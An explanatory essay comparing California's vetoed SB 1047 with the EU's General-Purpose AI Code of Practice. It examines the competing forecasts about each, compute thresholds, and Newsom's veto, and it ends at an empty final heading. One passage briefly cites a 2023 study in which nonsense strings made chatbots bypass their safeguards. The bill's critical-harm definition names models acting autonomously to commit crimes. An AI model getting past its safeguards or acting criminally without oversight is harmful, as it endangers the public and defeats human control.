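# SB 1047, the EU Code of Practice, and whether better forecasts would have changed frontier AI law

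## What were SB 1047 and the EU Code, and what did lawmakers have to predict?

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence models. The state legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary European Union document from July 2025 that describes how companies that make general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do a wide range of tasks. Both texts deal mainly with catastrophic risks from the most capable models, known as frontier models. In both debates, some people predicted that rules would drive away innovation, and others predicted that disasters would follow without them. Lawmakers had to act before anyone could check either prediction.

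### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Most state AI laws at the time dealt with the outputs of AI systems, such as deepfakes or discriminatory decisions. The bill focused instead on how developers build their models, as Kohler (2024) pointed out in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) at a computing cost of over $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further, would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the operation thresholds every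 year, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

A compute threshold is a rule that takes effect once training passes a set number of operations. It is practical because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But it also relies on the prediction that danger grows with the size of the training run, which Newsom (2024) disputed in his veto message. In June 2024, the staff analysis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist."

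SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same scale of loss from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a crime if a person did it; or other harm of comparable severity. The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it, and the definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

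Developers of covered models would have had these main duties:

- Before training, they had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. They had to publish the protocol with redactions and show the full version to the state attorney general on request.
- Before release, they had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill barred release where an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.
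- From 1 January 2026, they had to hire an independent auditor every year.
- They had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or loss of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Courts could also award damages and issue orders. The bill also protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who could train a covered model, and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

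Legislators changed the bill considerably before passing it. The version before the Assembly committee in June would have created a Frontier Model Division to supervise developers, required "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, and delayed audits until 2028. The final version dropped the division, required "reasonable care" instead, and moved the audits up to 2026. A June prediction of SB 1047's effects was therefore about a different law from the one that reached the governor. The Senate had approved an early version 32–1. After the August amendments, the Assembly passed the bill 48–16 and the Senate passed it again 30–9. The governor vetoed it a month later.

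### The EU Code of Practice

The Code grew out of an existing law, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, with duties for providers of general-purpose models that would apply a year later. Article 53 covers documentation and copyright. Article 55 adds duties to assess and reduce "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in that class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, and it sets no minimum training cost. Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill in the detail, and the CADE Project's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* notes that the Code came out of that article.

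Thirteen independent experts led the drafting. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed them and ran the process. It called for participants on 30 July 2024 and opened the work on 30 September, the day after Newsom's veto, with an online plenary of nearly 1,000 people and organizations. The participants split into four working groups and commented on successive drafts. By the end, there had been more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops, according to the Commission's questions and answers on the Code. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page had listed May 2025 as the target, but the final text came out on 10 July.

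The EU Code of Practice has three chapters. Transparency and Copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while Safety and Security applies only to the few whose models may carry systemic risk. No company has to sign. The European Commission says the Code creates no obligations beyond those in the AI Act, and that signing gives providers a simpler way to prove compliance. Providers that don't sign can use what the Commission calls "alternative adequate means". On 1 August 2025, one day before the Act's duties for these providers took effect, the Commission published its opinion that the Code was adequate. In September 2026, the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta was not on the list.

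| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 21 May 2024 | California Senate passes an early version, 32–1 |
| 1 August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force |
| 28 August 2024 | California Assembly passes the amended bill, 48–16 |
| 29 August 2024 | Senate passes the amended bill, 30–9 |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 30 September 2024 | Drafting of the EU Code begins |
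| 10 July 2025 | Commission publishes the final Code |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to fine providers begins |

### Forecasts about two futures

People who argued over these texts were making consequence forecasts, which are predictions of what will happen because a law passes or because it does not. Making such a forecast means comparing a future with the law to a future without it, and only one of the two ever takes place. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so we can observe California without the law but not what would have happened if he had signed it.

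Suppose a woman has a job interview at nine and can either drive or take the train. "If I take the train, there is a 90 percent chance that I will be on time" is a conditional forecast, meaning a probability for an outcome given a stated decision. She takes the train and arrives at ten to nine. The counterfactual is what would have happened if she had driven, which she will never know for certain. Resolution means settling the forecast by a rule fixed in advance, such as counting her as on time if she is at the reception desk by nine by the office clock. Calibration is how closely her stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If she was on time on about ninety of a hundred mornings when she said 90 percent, she is well calibrated. A single late arrival would be little evidence either way.

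Her forecast about the train is not yet a claim about how taking the train affects when she arrives. Suppose she takes it only when snow has blocked the roads. Her record will then show more late arrivals by train than by car, although the train was the better choice on those mornings. A forecast of the chance of an AI disaster "given that the governor signs" has the same problem. A governor might sign because a frightening incident had just occurred, so disaster could be more likely given a signature than given a veto, even if the law itself made disaster less likely. A lawmaker needs to know what difference the signature makes with everything else held equal.

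Forecasts about laws are harder to resolve than forecasts about trains. "SB 1047 will stifle innovation" cannot be judged right or wrong until someone specifies what to count, where and by what date. The bill's definition of critical harm comes closer to a usable rule because it includes a dollar figure. But whoever scores such a forecast would still have to decide whether a model had "materially enabled" an attack, and whether the attackers could have found the same information elsewhere. Measuring calibration also requires many forecasts, and a legislature votes on a given bill only once or twice. A forecaster's record therefore has to come from other questions, and readers have to judge how far skill at those carries over.

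### Dueling certitudes

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has studied how experts advise governments when the evidence cannot settle a question. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), he criticized exact predictions based on unsupported assumptions. He called one form of this "dueling certitudes," in which experts make contradictory predictions, each stated as if certain.

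Manski's main example came from American drug policy in the 1990s. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, concluded that treating heavy users was a far cheaper way to cut cocaine consumption than targeting supply abroad. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses concluded that disrupting supply near its source was cost-effective. A National Research Council committee chaired by Manski examined both studies and found that neither gave a persuasive basis for policy, because each depended on strong assumptions that the data could not support. The dispute over SB 1047 was somewhat similar. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that the bill's requirements "are not onerous", while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whom Kohler quotes, argued that it would "stifle innovation".

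Manski's remedy is to report a range. The analyst starts with what the data show under the weakest assumptions, then explicitly adds stronger assumptions, so that readers can see how much the answer depends on each one. In 1998, he and the criminologist Daniel Nagin used this method to study whether confining young offenders in Utah led to more or less reoffending than milder sentences. Each offender had received only one sentence, so they could not observe whether the same person would have reoffended under the other.

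Suppose, for example, that courts confine 20 of 100 offenders, and that 15 of those 20 and 48 of the other 80 reoffend. If the courts had confined all 100, between 15 and 95 would have reoffended, depending on how many of the other 80 did. If they had confined nobody, between 48 and 68 would have. Confining everyone rather than no one could therefore reduce the number of reoffenders by up to 53 or increase it by up to 47, so the data alone are not enough to tell whether confinement helps. In the Utah study, the answer depended on how judges were assumed to choose sentences. The evidence suggested that confinement increased reoffending on average if judges chose whichever sentence they expected to minimize it, but reduced it if they simply confined the riskiest offenders.

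An unsupported single number does not reduce uncertainty, and an official who does not know that two experts differ in their assumptions cannot ask which assumption is more believable. The usual complaint is that officials have no use for ranges. Manski retells a story, possibly apocryphal, in which President Lyndon Johnson tells an economist that ranges are for cattle and that he wants a number. The complaint has some merit, because a range can be too wide to favor any course of action.

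### The four quantities

A lawmaker facing either text needed estimates of four quantities.

Lawmakers first had to estimate the chance of serious harm without the law, because the other estimates build on it. According to Kohler, the two sides in California disagreed about, among other things, whether frontier models pose catastrophic risk at all and whether the federal government would act in time if they do. A forecaster who expects Congress to pass a good law should estimate a lower chance of harm in California without SB 1047. The baseline was different in Europe, where the AI Act would bind providers with or without the Code. Without the Code, providers would still have general legal duties, but there would be much less agreement on how to meet them.

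Lawmakers also had to predict how much the law would lower that chance. A duty to test changes little at a company that already tests its models thoroughly, and a law may miss the dangerous models altogether. Kohler's remaining premise, whether regulating misuse would work better, also depends on this prediction, but it compares the law with another law instead of with no law.

The law's cost includes auditors and paperwork, which accountants can estimate. It also includes products that nobody builds and companies that move away, which are hard to count because they leave little evidence.

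The expected benefit of a law is the chance of harm, times the share of that chance the law removes, times the size of the harm. For example, if the chance of a $10 billion disaster over ten years is between 2 and 20 percent, and the law would remove between a tenth and a half of it, the expected benefit is between $20 million and $1 billion. If the law costs between $50 million and $300 million, the ranges overlap and cannot by themselves settle whether to sign it. Minimax regret, a rule Manski has explored for such cases, is to pick the option whose worst possible mistake is smaller. Signing could turn out $280 million worse than a veto, and a veto could turn out $950 million worse than signing, so the rule leads to signing. If the disaster would instead do $1 billion of harm, the expected benefit falls to between $2 million and $100 million. Signing could then be a $298 million mistake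 and a veto only a $50 million one, so the rule leads to a veto.

The fourth quantity is the period over which lawmakers count the other three. Compliance costs start early. SB 1047 would have required audits from January 2026, but the harms it addressed might have come in two years, in twenty, or never. Someone who counts costs and benefits over the first two years will tend to conclude that the law isn't worth its costs, while someone who agrees on every yearly figure but counts over twenty years may not. In the EU, the European Commission can fine providers only from 2 August 2026, and providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

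## What did supporters and opponents predict SB 1047 would do?

Opponents of SB 1047 predicted that it would slow AI research, push companies and engineers out of California, and discourage developers from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. Supporters predicted that it would make a catastrophe less likely at a modest cost to a few large companies. Hardly anyone on either side gave a probability or a deadline. Several well-known predictions were about earlier versions of the bill. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists ten amended versions between March and August 2024, the last two from 19 and 22 August.

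### Slower innovation and lost companies

In a letter to Senator Wiener opposing SB 1047 on 21 August 2024, OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, wrote that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and lead engineers and entrepreneurs "to leave the state in search of greater opportunity elsewhere" (OpenAI, 2024). It did not estimate how many would leave, how soon, or with what probability, and it did not name a provision that would drive them away. It argued that the federal government should write the rules because frontier AI affects national security and competition with other countries, and that a "patchwork of state laws" would hold developers back.

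A federal law with the same duties would have cost OpenAI about as much in testing and audits. OpenAI's prediction therefore makes sense mainly if the company expected Congress to pass a lighter law or California's rules to conflict with those of other states. It cited several bills in Congress and President Biden's executive order on AI as evidence that federal policy was making progress.

OpenAI also quoted Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, who saw a "real risk" that companies would "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California." Incorporating elsewhere would probably not have helped them, because the bill defined a developer by what it trained, not where it was. Wiener replied to OpenAI that the bill would apply to any company doing business in the state. A company could have avoided the bill by withholding its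 model from Californians, but it would have lost customers in the most populous state. Lofgren's warning is more plausible for models with few paying users than for a product like ChatGPT.

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), a business association, went further. In a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) quoted in its analysis for a 2 April hearing, the coalition wrote that the bill "illogically prevents" developers "from training frontier models altogether." The version of the bill at that time would have required developers to determine before training whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities. The coalition argued that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so no developer could ever start training.

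The Senate committee's staff answered that a developer only had to determine *whether* it could rule those capabilities out. If it could not, it could still train the model with safeguards such as cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down. In June, however, the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) agreed with CalChamber that the rule put developers "in an impossible position." Their amendments removed the exemption that depended on that rule, so every covered model would need a safety protocol. The dispute was about what the text required, and an amendment settled it, although the coalition had presented its objection as a prediction.

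CalChamber's coalition also wrote in April that regulatory uncertainty "will inevitably discourage economic and technological innovation," and it used "inevitably" again in June. By contrast, Wiener predicted that the bill would "promote the growth of the AI industry" through CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups and researchers. The final text made CalCompute conditional on money from a later state budget, so his prediction depended on that funding.

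### The Encina study

CalChamber's main economic evidence was *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills*, a six-page study that the consulting firm Encina Advisors published on 12 August 2024. The firm concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries "will cease operations or will move out of state" because of SB 1047. It expressed no doubt about this, but gave no date and no number of companies, jobs or dollars that the state would lose. It wrote that the loss was difficult to quantify because the industry was "nascent".

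Most of Encina's figures describe how large the industry already was. California had 32 of the 50 companies on a Forbes list of promising private AI firms, and startups in the San Francisco Bay Area raised $27.4 billion in 2023. These figures show how much California could lose, but a prediction also needs an estimate of the share it would lose. Encina estimated that workers in one research industry paid about $1.86 billion in state income tax. The state would lose $18.6 million a year if SB 1047 drove away 1 percent of that revenue, and $930 million if it drove away half. The study gives no reason to prefer either figure.

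The $1.86 billion comes from 111,259 jobs in one category of the federal industry classification: research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, except nanotechnology and biotechnology. Encina chose the category because it includes companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but it also includes laboratories that have nothing to do with AI. Anthropic (2024), which makes the Claude models and would have been one of the main companies under the bill, told the Assembly Appropriations Committee in July that it employed "hundreds of people in California." Even if every frontier developer had left California, most of the 111,259 jobs would probably have stayed.

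The study also twice misstates the growth of California's capital gains tax. Encina wrote that the tax had grown 32 percent over ten years, from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion, but the increase is 132 percent. The later figure is 2.32 times the earlier one, which may explain the mistake. The mistake understates growth, so it did not help CalChamber's case.

A more serious problem in checking the prediction is that Encina reported two incompatible starting points. It cited one source that put the Bay Area's share of American AI-related job postings at 59 percent in late 2023, and another that put all of California's share of AI postings at 15.31 percent for the year. The two sources must have counted different things, so anyone trying to tell whether jobs had left would first have to choose between them.

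Encina predicted the losses because it expected SB 1047 to leave companies unsure about their liability. Its discussion of startups relied on a June question-and-answer article by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in them. One question in the article was about what counted toward the bill's $100 million threshold: "Do you include the data set acquisition or the researcher salaries?" The bill already specified that only the cost of computing counted. Another question, whether to count earlier training runs, was harder to answer.

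Andreessen Horowitz also predicted that the bill would cover more startups as computing power grew. But the bill would have covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. As computing got cheaper, a model could pass the first threshold without reaching the second, so only the few startups that could spend around $100 million on computing for one model had reason to worry.

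Encina argued that larger developers might be unable to affirm that their models posed no unreasonable risk. It cited a 2023 study in which researchers used strings of apparent nonsense to make several leading chatbots ignore their safeguards. This is a reasonable concern about compliance, but the study also supports the case for the bill, because a dangerous model is more likely to do harm if its safeguards fail this easily.

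Encina wrote about the bill before the August amendments softened it. CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) repeated Encina's conclusion on 23 August, one day after the final amendments. Lighter rules should have led fewer companies to leave, but Encina had never estimated how many would, so there was no figure to revise.

### Open models

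Meta and some other companies publish the weights of their models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run and modify them. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X in June 2024 that making developers liable for bad uses of products built with their technology would stop technology development. Fei-Fei Li predicted in *Fortune* in early August that the bill would hold back open-source developers and academic researchers, who depend on models that large companies release. That week, CalChamber (2024) publicized a computer scientist's *Fortune* commentary against the bill, along with opposition from academics at Stanford, the University of Southern California and seven University of California campuses.

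Li's concerns included the bill's shutdown requirement, because programmers might not build on a model that its developer could switch off. Amendments in June had already limited this requirement to copies the developer controlled, and the Assembly committee's staff wrote that open-source developers could "rest easy."

Liability was a better reason to expect fewer open models. The final bill banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, including through copies that somebody else had cheaply modified. Meta cannot control what people do with an open model after they download it, and a little further training can remove its safeguards. If nobody can build safeguards that survive this, SB 1047 would have stopped companies from releasing open models, but only once those models became dangerous enough. LeCun's prediction therefore depends on how soon that happens. Someone who thinks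 such models are decades away should expect that the bill would have had little effect on open releases until then, unless companies held models back out of caution.

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who co-founded the copyright-licensing organization Creative Commons, argued that the bill would help open models. He expected it to make them safer and more popular with developers, because both harm and liability for harm would be less likely. Lessig and LeCun could both have been right if companies released fewer open models but each one attracted more users.

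The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, predicted in June that the bill would "entrench the largest incumbent players," because models built on an existing large model would get special treatment and new ones would not. This is hard to reconcile with the prediction that the large companies would leave, since a company has less reason to leave if it expects the law to protect it from competitors.

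### Catastrophic harm

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote that if California did not act, "the safety of its citizens could be imperiled." No later event could disprove this, because it was a claim only about what could happen. Another sponsor, the youth organization Encode Justice, wrote that models over the 10^26 threshold did not yet publicly exist but were "anticipated to emerge soon." Anyone could have checked that prediction if it had included a date.

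The Chamber of Progress told the Senate committee that developers would have to guard against "nightmare scenarios for which there is no basis in reality." The committee's staff replied with statements from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers and both supporters of the bill. Hinton called the risks "very real." The statements were good evidence that serious experts were worried, but neither researcher estimated how likely a catastrophe was or how much SB 1047 would reduce the chance.

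Anthropic came closer to a forecast. In its July letter, it declined to support the bill without changes. It saw a "strong likelihood" that AI systems would be capable of catastrophic harm "in the near future," but also a "substantial risk" that the state would be wrong about which precautions work. Legislators then accepted many of its proposals. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs," and added, "we are not certain of this." It saw a potential for serious misuse "perhaps in as little as 1-3 years," and thought companies like itself could feasibly meet the cost of compliance.

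This prediction is more specific than OpenAI's letter, but it is still hard to score. "In as little as" gives the earliest date when misuse might become possible, but not the latest. If nothing had happened by August 2027, Anthropic could say it had never ruled out 2030. "Likely" is also vague. American intelligence agencies use the word for chances between 55 and 80 percent, but other readers might take it to mean 51 or 90 percent. Anthropic also predicted a *potential* for misuse, which could exist for years before anyone took advantage of it.

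Anthropic did explain how the bill would help. Some companies still had no plan for managing catastrophic risks, it said, and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs. The bill would require each company to have a plan and be honest about it. It would also make a company more likely to be liable for a catastrophe if its plan had been poor, which would encourage companies to write good plans and invest in safety research.

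In its July letter, Anthropic defended this use of liability by comparing a model to a laptop. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts do not blame the manufacturer, because a laptop cannot refuse to help. A developer, however, can in principle train a model to refuse. That training might not work, as the study Encina cited suggests, which weakens the argument.

Anthropic was not a neutral forecaster, because it already had a safety policy similar to the one the bill required. The bill would therefore have cost it less than it cost a competitor without such a policy. Anthropic also admitted that a badly run system could produce audits that do "not focus on the core safety aspects of the bill."

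Supporters and OpenAI also disagreed about Congress. Anthropic worried that federal action "simply will not occur in the necessary window of time." At a Senate hearing on 23 April, according to a CalMatters transcript, Wiener argued that Congress had failed to regulate social media and data privacy despite years of bipartisan support for action. OpenAI expected a federal framework to be the better approach.

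### The official analyses

The Assembly committee's staff called the requirements "not onerous" and wrote in June that the bill "does not create exorbitant costs for startups." They cited the $100 million threshold and pointed out that the bill's risk assessments resembled national and international guidelines and procedures that developers already claimed to follow. They also noted that developers had to be able to shut down only the models they controlled. These are good reasons to expect a low cost, but the staff did not estimate it in dollars or working hours.

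The Senate committee's staff made a similar argument. They noted that seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, had promised the White House in 2023 to test their systems before release. They also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had testified that the company spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it.

This argument also weakens the case for the bill, since a bill that companies already satisfy prevents little harm. Supporters could reply that a company might break its promises when a competitor was about to release a better model, and that a legal duty would make this less likely. But the bill would then burden the company, which would have to delay its own release. A lawmaker should therefore have been suspicious of anyone who claimed that the bill would change nothing for developers and also make the public much safer.

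The analyses made more cautious predictions about the compute threshold. The Assembly staff considered it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. They also thought that models trained with 10^26 operations might be harmless, or that smaller ones might be dangerous. They proposed letting regulators change the threshold from 2027, which made it less important to get the forecast right in 2024. But this meant companies could not know in advance which models the rules would cover, which was one of Encina's and Andreessen Horowitz's complaints.

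The state would also have had to pay for the attorney general's enforcement and the new Board of Frontier Models. The two policy committees only marked the bill as having a fiscal effect. The Appropriations committees were responsible for estimating that effect, and they analyzed the bill on 3 May, 16 May and 5 August. All three analyses came before amendments removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill, so any estimate in them would have included the cost of an agency that the final bill did not create.

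Later estimates for similar proposals give a rough idea of what SB 1047 would have cost the state. For SB 53, the narrower law that California passed in 2025, an analysis by the California Legislature put the Department of Justice's costs in the low millions of dollars a year. In January 2026, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the legislature on the budget, estimated that a proposed ballot measure to create a commission overseeing frontier AI companies would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year. The office wrote that whether companies would change their research or investment in California in response "is uncertain." SB 1047 would have created a board but no comparable commission, so its costs to the state were probably closer to those of SB 53. Either amount is far smaller than the billions in Encina's study, so the decision depended far more on the private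 costs and on the benefits, and neither committee had quantified those.

### Six predictions as questions

The table below rewrites six of these predictions so that someone could resolve them.

| Prediction | Question that could be resolved | What had to be added |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: engineers will "leave the state" | Will California's share of American AI job postings in 2026, as the data company Lightcast counts them, be below 13 percent? | A measure, a baseline (15.31 percent in 2023), the size of the fall and a year |
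| Encina Advisors: "substantial portions" of the industry will close or move | By the end of 2027, will at least 7 of the 32 California companies on Forbes's 2024 list have closed or moved their headquarters out of the state? | A list of companies, a number for "substantial", a deadline and a rule for mergers |
| LeCun: liability will stop development | By the end of 2026, will an American company publish the weights of a model that meets the bill's compute and cost thresholds? | A type of release, a size of model and a deadline |
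| Anthropic: a potential for serious misuse, perhaps in as little as 1–3 years | By 21 August 2027, will a published controlled trial show that an AI model at least doubled beginners' success at laboratory tasks relevant to biological weapons? | One kind of misuse, a standard of evidence and a latest date |
| Anthropic: Congress will not act in time | By 21 August 2027, will a federal law require developers to test frontier models for catastrophic risks? | A deadline for "in time" and a minimum content for the law |
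| Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection: "not onerous" | In the first year of audits, will the median covered developer spend less than 1 percent of its training compute cost on compliance? | A ceiling, a definition of compliance costs and someone to collect the figures |

The people who made the predictions might object to the chosen thresholds. Seven of 32 companies is about a fifth, but Encina could say that a tenth would already be substantial. A forecaster can avoid this argument by giving probabilities for several thresholds. For example, she might give a 60 percent chance that at least two companies close or leave, a 25 percent chance that at least four do, and a 5 percent chance that at least seven do. Readers can then decide what counts as substantial.

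Some of the 32 companies would fail or move in any three-year period, whatever California did. To estimate SB 1047's effect, the forecaster therefore has to answer twice, once assuming Newsom signs the bill and once assuming he vetoes it. If she thinks the chance of losing at least four companies is 25 percent with the bill and 20 percent without it, she thinks the bill adds 5 percentage points. A legislator who heard only the 25 percent figure might blame the bill for all of it. The questions about jobs and open models also need two answers.

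The question about compliance costs makes sense only if the bill becomes law. The one about laboratory tasks depends very little on Newsom's decision, since developers in other states and countries could build such a model too. The bill's effect on the question about Congress is less clear. A California law could have made Congress more likely to act, because companies that disliked it would have asked for a federal law to replace it. It could also have made Congress less likely to act, because the problem would have seemed less urgent.

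The questions also leave out things that people cared about. Trials of laboratory tasks don't cover cyberattacks. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, warned in April that the $500 million damage threshold would be "extremely challenging to practically assess" in early testing. Job postings might stay the same while the best engineers moved away. Asking several questions about each prediction would help, although each one would take work to write and score.

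### Predictions inside poll questions

Both sides also used polls, and some questions contained predictions about the bill. CalChamber told voters in its poll that SB 1047 would create a state agency to decide how companies could develop AI models, and that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. It added that some people said such rules could lead companies to leave and take jobs and investment with them. Only 28 percent of respondents supported the bill.

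The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, ran three polls in July and August 2024. In its last question, it told respondents that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. It didn't mention any costs. Support across the three polls ranged from roughly 54 to 74 percent, including the margins of error.

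CalChamber's description of the fines was misleading. The bill capped a first penalty at 10 percent of the cost of a model's computing, so a $20 million fine would have required a model with at least $200 million of computing, more than small startups usually buy. The institute's question was closer to the bill's text, but it mentioned only precautions against catastrophe, so a respondent who knew nothing else about the bill would have had little reason to oppose it.

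The polls differed in their samples, dates and wording, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap came from the predictions. A pollster could have measured this by giving each description to a random half of one sample. But a gap of at least 26 percentage points is large, and few respondents are likely to have known much about the bill beyond what the pollster told them. A lawmaker who cited either result as public opinion would partly have been repeating one side's forecast.

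## Why did Governor Newsom veto SB 1047?

Newsom's official reason for vetoing SB 1047 was that it regulated AI models by their size instead of by how people use them. Many of the bill's supporters did not believe him. In the weeks before the veto, he had talked mainly about the damage the bill might do to California's AI industry, while companies, investors and members of Congress pressed him to reject it. Only Newsom and his staff know how much each of these mattered, but his words and actions give the most support to worry about the industry and much less to the argument about size.

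### The veto message

Newsom made three forecasts in his veto message to the state Senate. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security," that smaller, specialized models may turn out to be "equally or even more dangerous," and that the bill might curtail "the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good."

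Newsom used words like "could" and "may", which allow for any chance above zero, and he gave no dates. His forecast about smaller models would come true if one such model proved dangerous in 2025 or in 2060, and no event could prove it false. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, asked opponents of regulation to be explicit about how severe, likely and imminent they expect the harms of AI to be. Newsom called the threats real but did not say how likely a catastrophe was or how soon it might come.

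The forecast about smaller models is also a weak reason for a veto. Suppose that half of the risk of catastrophe comes from models below the bill's threshold. SB 1047 would have done nothing about that half, but it could still have reduced the other half, which is better than no law if the bill does little enough harm. To justify a veto, Newsom also needed one of his other forecasts, either that the harm to innovation would outweigh the partial protection or that people would feel so safe that lawmakers would neglect the remaining danger. He did not estimate the harm to innovation or explain why lawmakers would neglect the danger.

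Newsom objected that the bill ignored whether an AI system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. For example, SB 1047 would have covered a large model that answers customer-service questions but not a small one that helps run an electrical grid.

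The claim about basic functions is partly right. The developer of a covered model would have had the same duties whether customers later used it for chemistry or for customer service. But a company that only used the model to answer customers would have had none. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, made a more basic objection in his newsletter, thezvi. He thinks rules about use cannot prevent a catastrophe, because people can put a general model to any use once it is available. A hospital or an electricity company will probably obey such rules, but someone building a biological weapon will not. Rules about use are therefore a reasonable way to address accidents and careless decisions, but a poor way to stop the deliberate attacks that SB 1047 was partly meant to prevent.

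Newsom accepted much of the supporters' case. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he wanted safety protocols and severe consequences for bad actors. OpenAI and Representative Lofgren had argued that the federal government should write the rules, but Newsom sided with Wiener, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. But when he vetoed another Wiener bill that month, on speed warnings in new cars, he objected that it would create a "patchwork of regulations" while federal regulators were still studying the technology (CalMatters, 2024).

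But Newsom refused to "settle for a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He did not define the phrase, which probably means measuring how AI abilities have grown and forecasting how they will change. He therefore rejected SB 1047 partly for lacking a forecast, though he cited no such analysis for his own three forecasts. He also did not say what result would have been enough for him to sign. He announced a group of experts to do the work, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

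Asking for empirical evidence is consistent with refusing to wait for a catastrophe if laboratory tests count as evidence, because a test can show that a model would help someone make a weapon before anyone makes one. SB 1047 would have required developers to run such tests. Newsom could have replied that a state should see the results before it decides which models to regulate, but he did not.

### His remarks in September

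On 17 September, Newsom discussed the bill with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, at its Dreamforce conference. He said, "I can't solve for everything," and worried about the bill's "outsized impact" and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community," according to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024). A chilling effect occurs when people avoid a lawful activity because they fear legal trouble.

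In Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024), Newsom said that California dominated AI and "I don't want to lose that." He said that signing the wrong bills over a few years could have a "profound impact" on the state's competitiveness. This is closer to a usable forecast than anything in the veto message because it specifies a rough time frame and what would suffer. He also called some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical."

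Opponents of the bill had used the phrase "chilling effect" before Newsom did. *Open Letter*, a petition asking him to veto the bill, predicted a chilling effect on AI investment and small businesses, and its organizers had updated the list of signatures the day before he spoke. The phrase is common in arguments about law, so this is weak evidence that he took it from them.

Newsom said at the conference that he was weighing demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones. That distinction should also have counted against his own worry about a chilling effect, which was as hypothetical as the attacks SB 1047 aimed to prevent, since the bill had never been in force. Opponents could have made the effect more demonstrable by finding, for example, a developer who had postponed a release because of the bill.

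In an interview that month, Newsom described listening backstage as two leaders in the field argued over whether he should sign. He recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) that one said "absolutely" and the other "absolutely not", a small example of Manski's dueling certitudes. He said that the bill had "created its own weather system" and that with bills like it, the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was." He may have been joking. If he meant it, he was still undecided in mid-September and the order of his phone calls affected his decision.

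### Doubts about the stated reason

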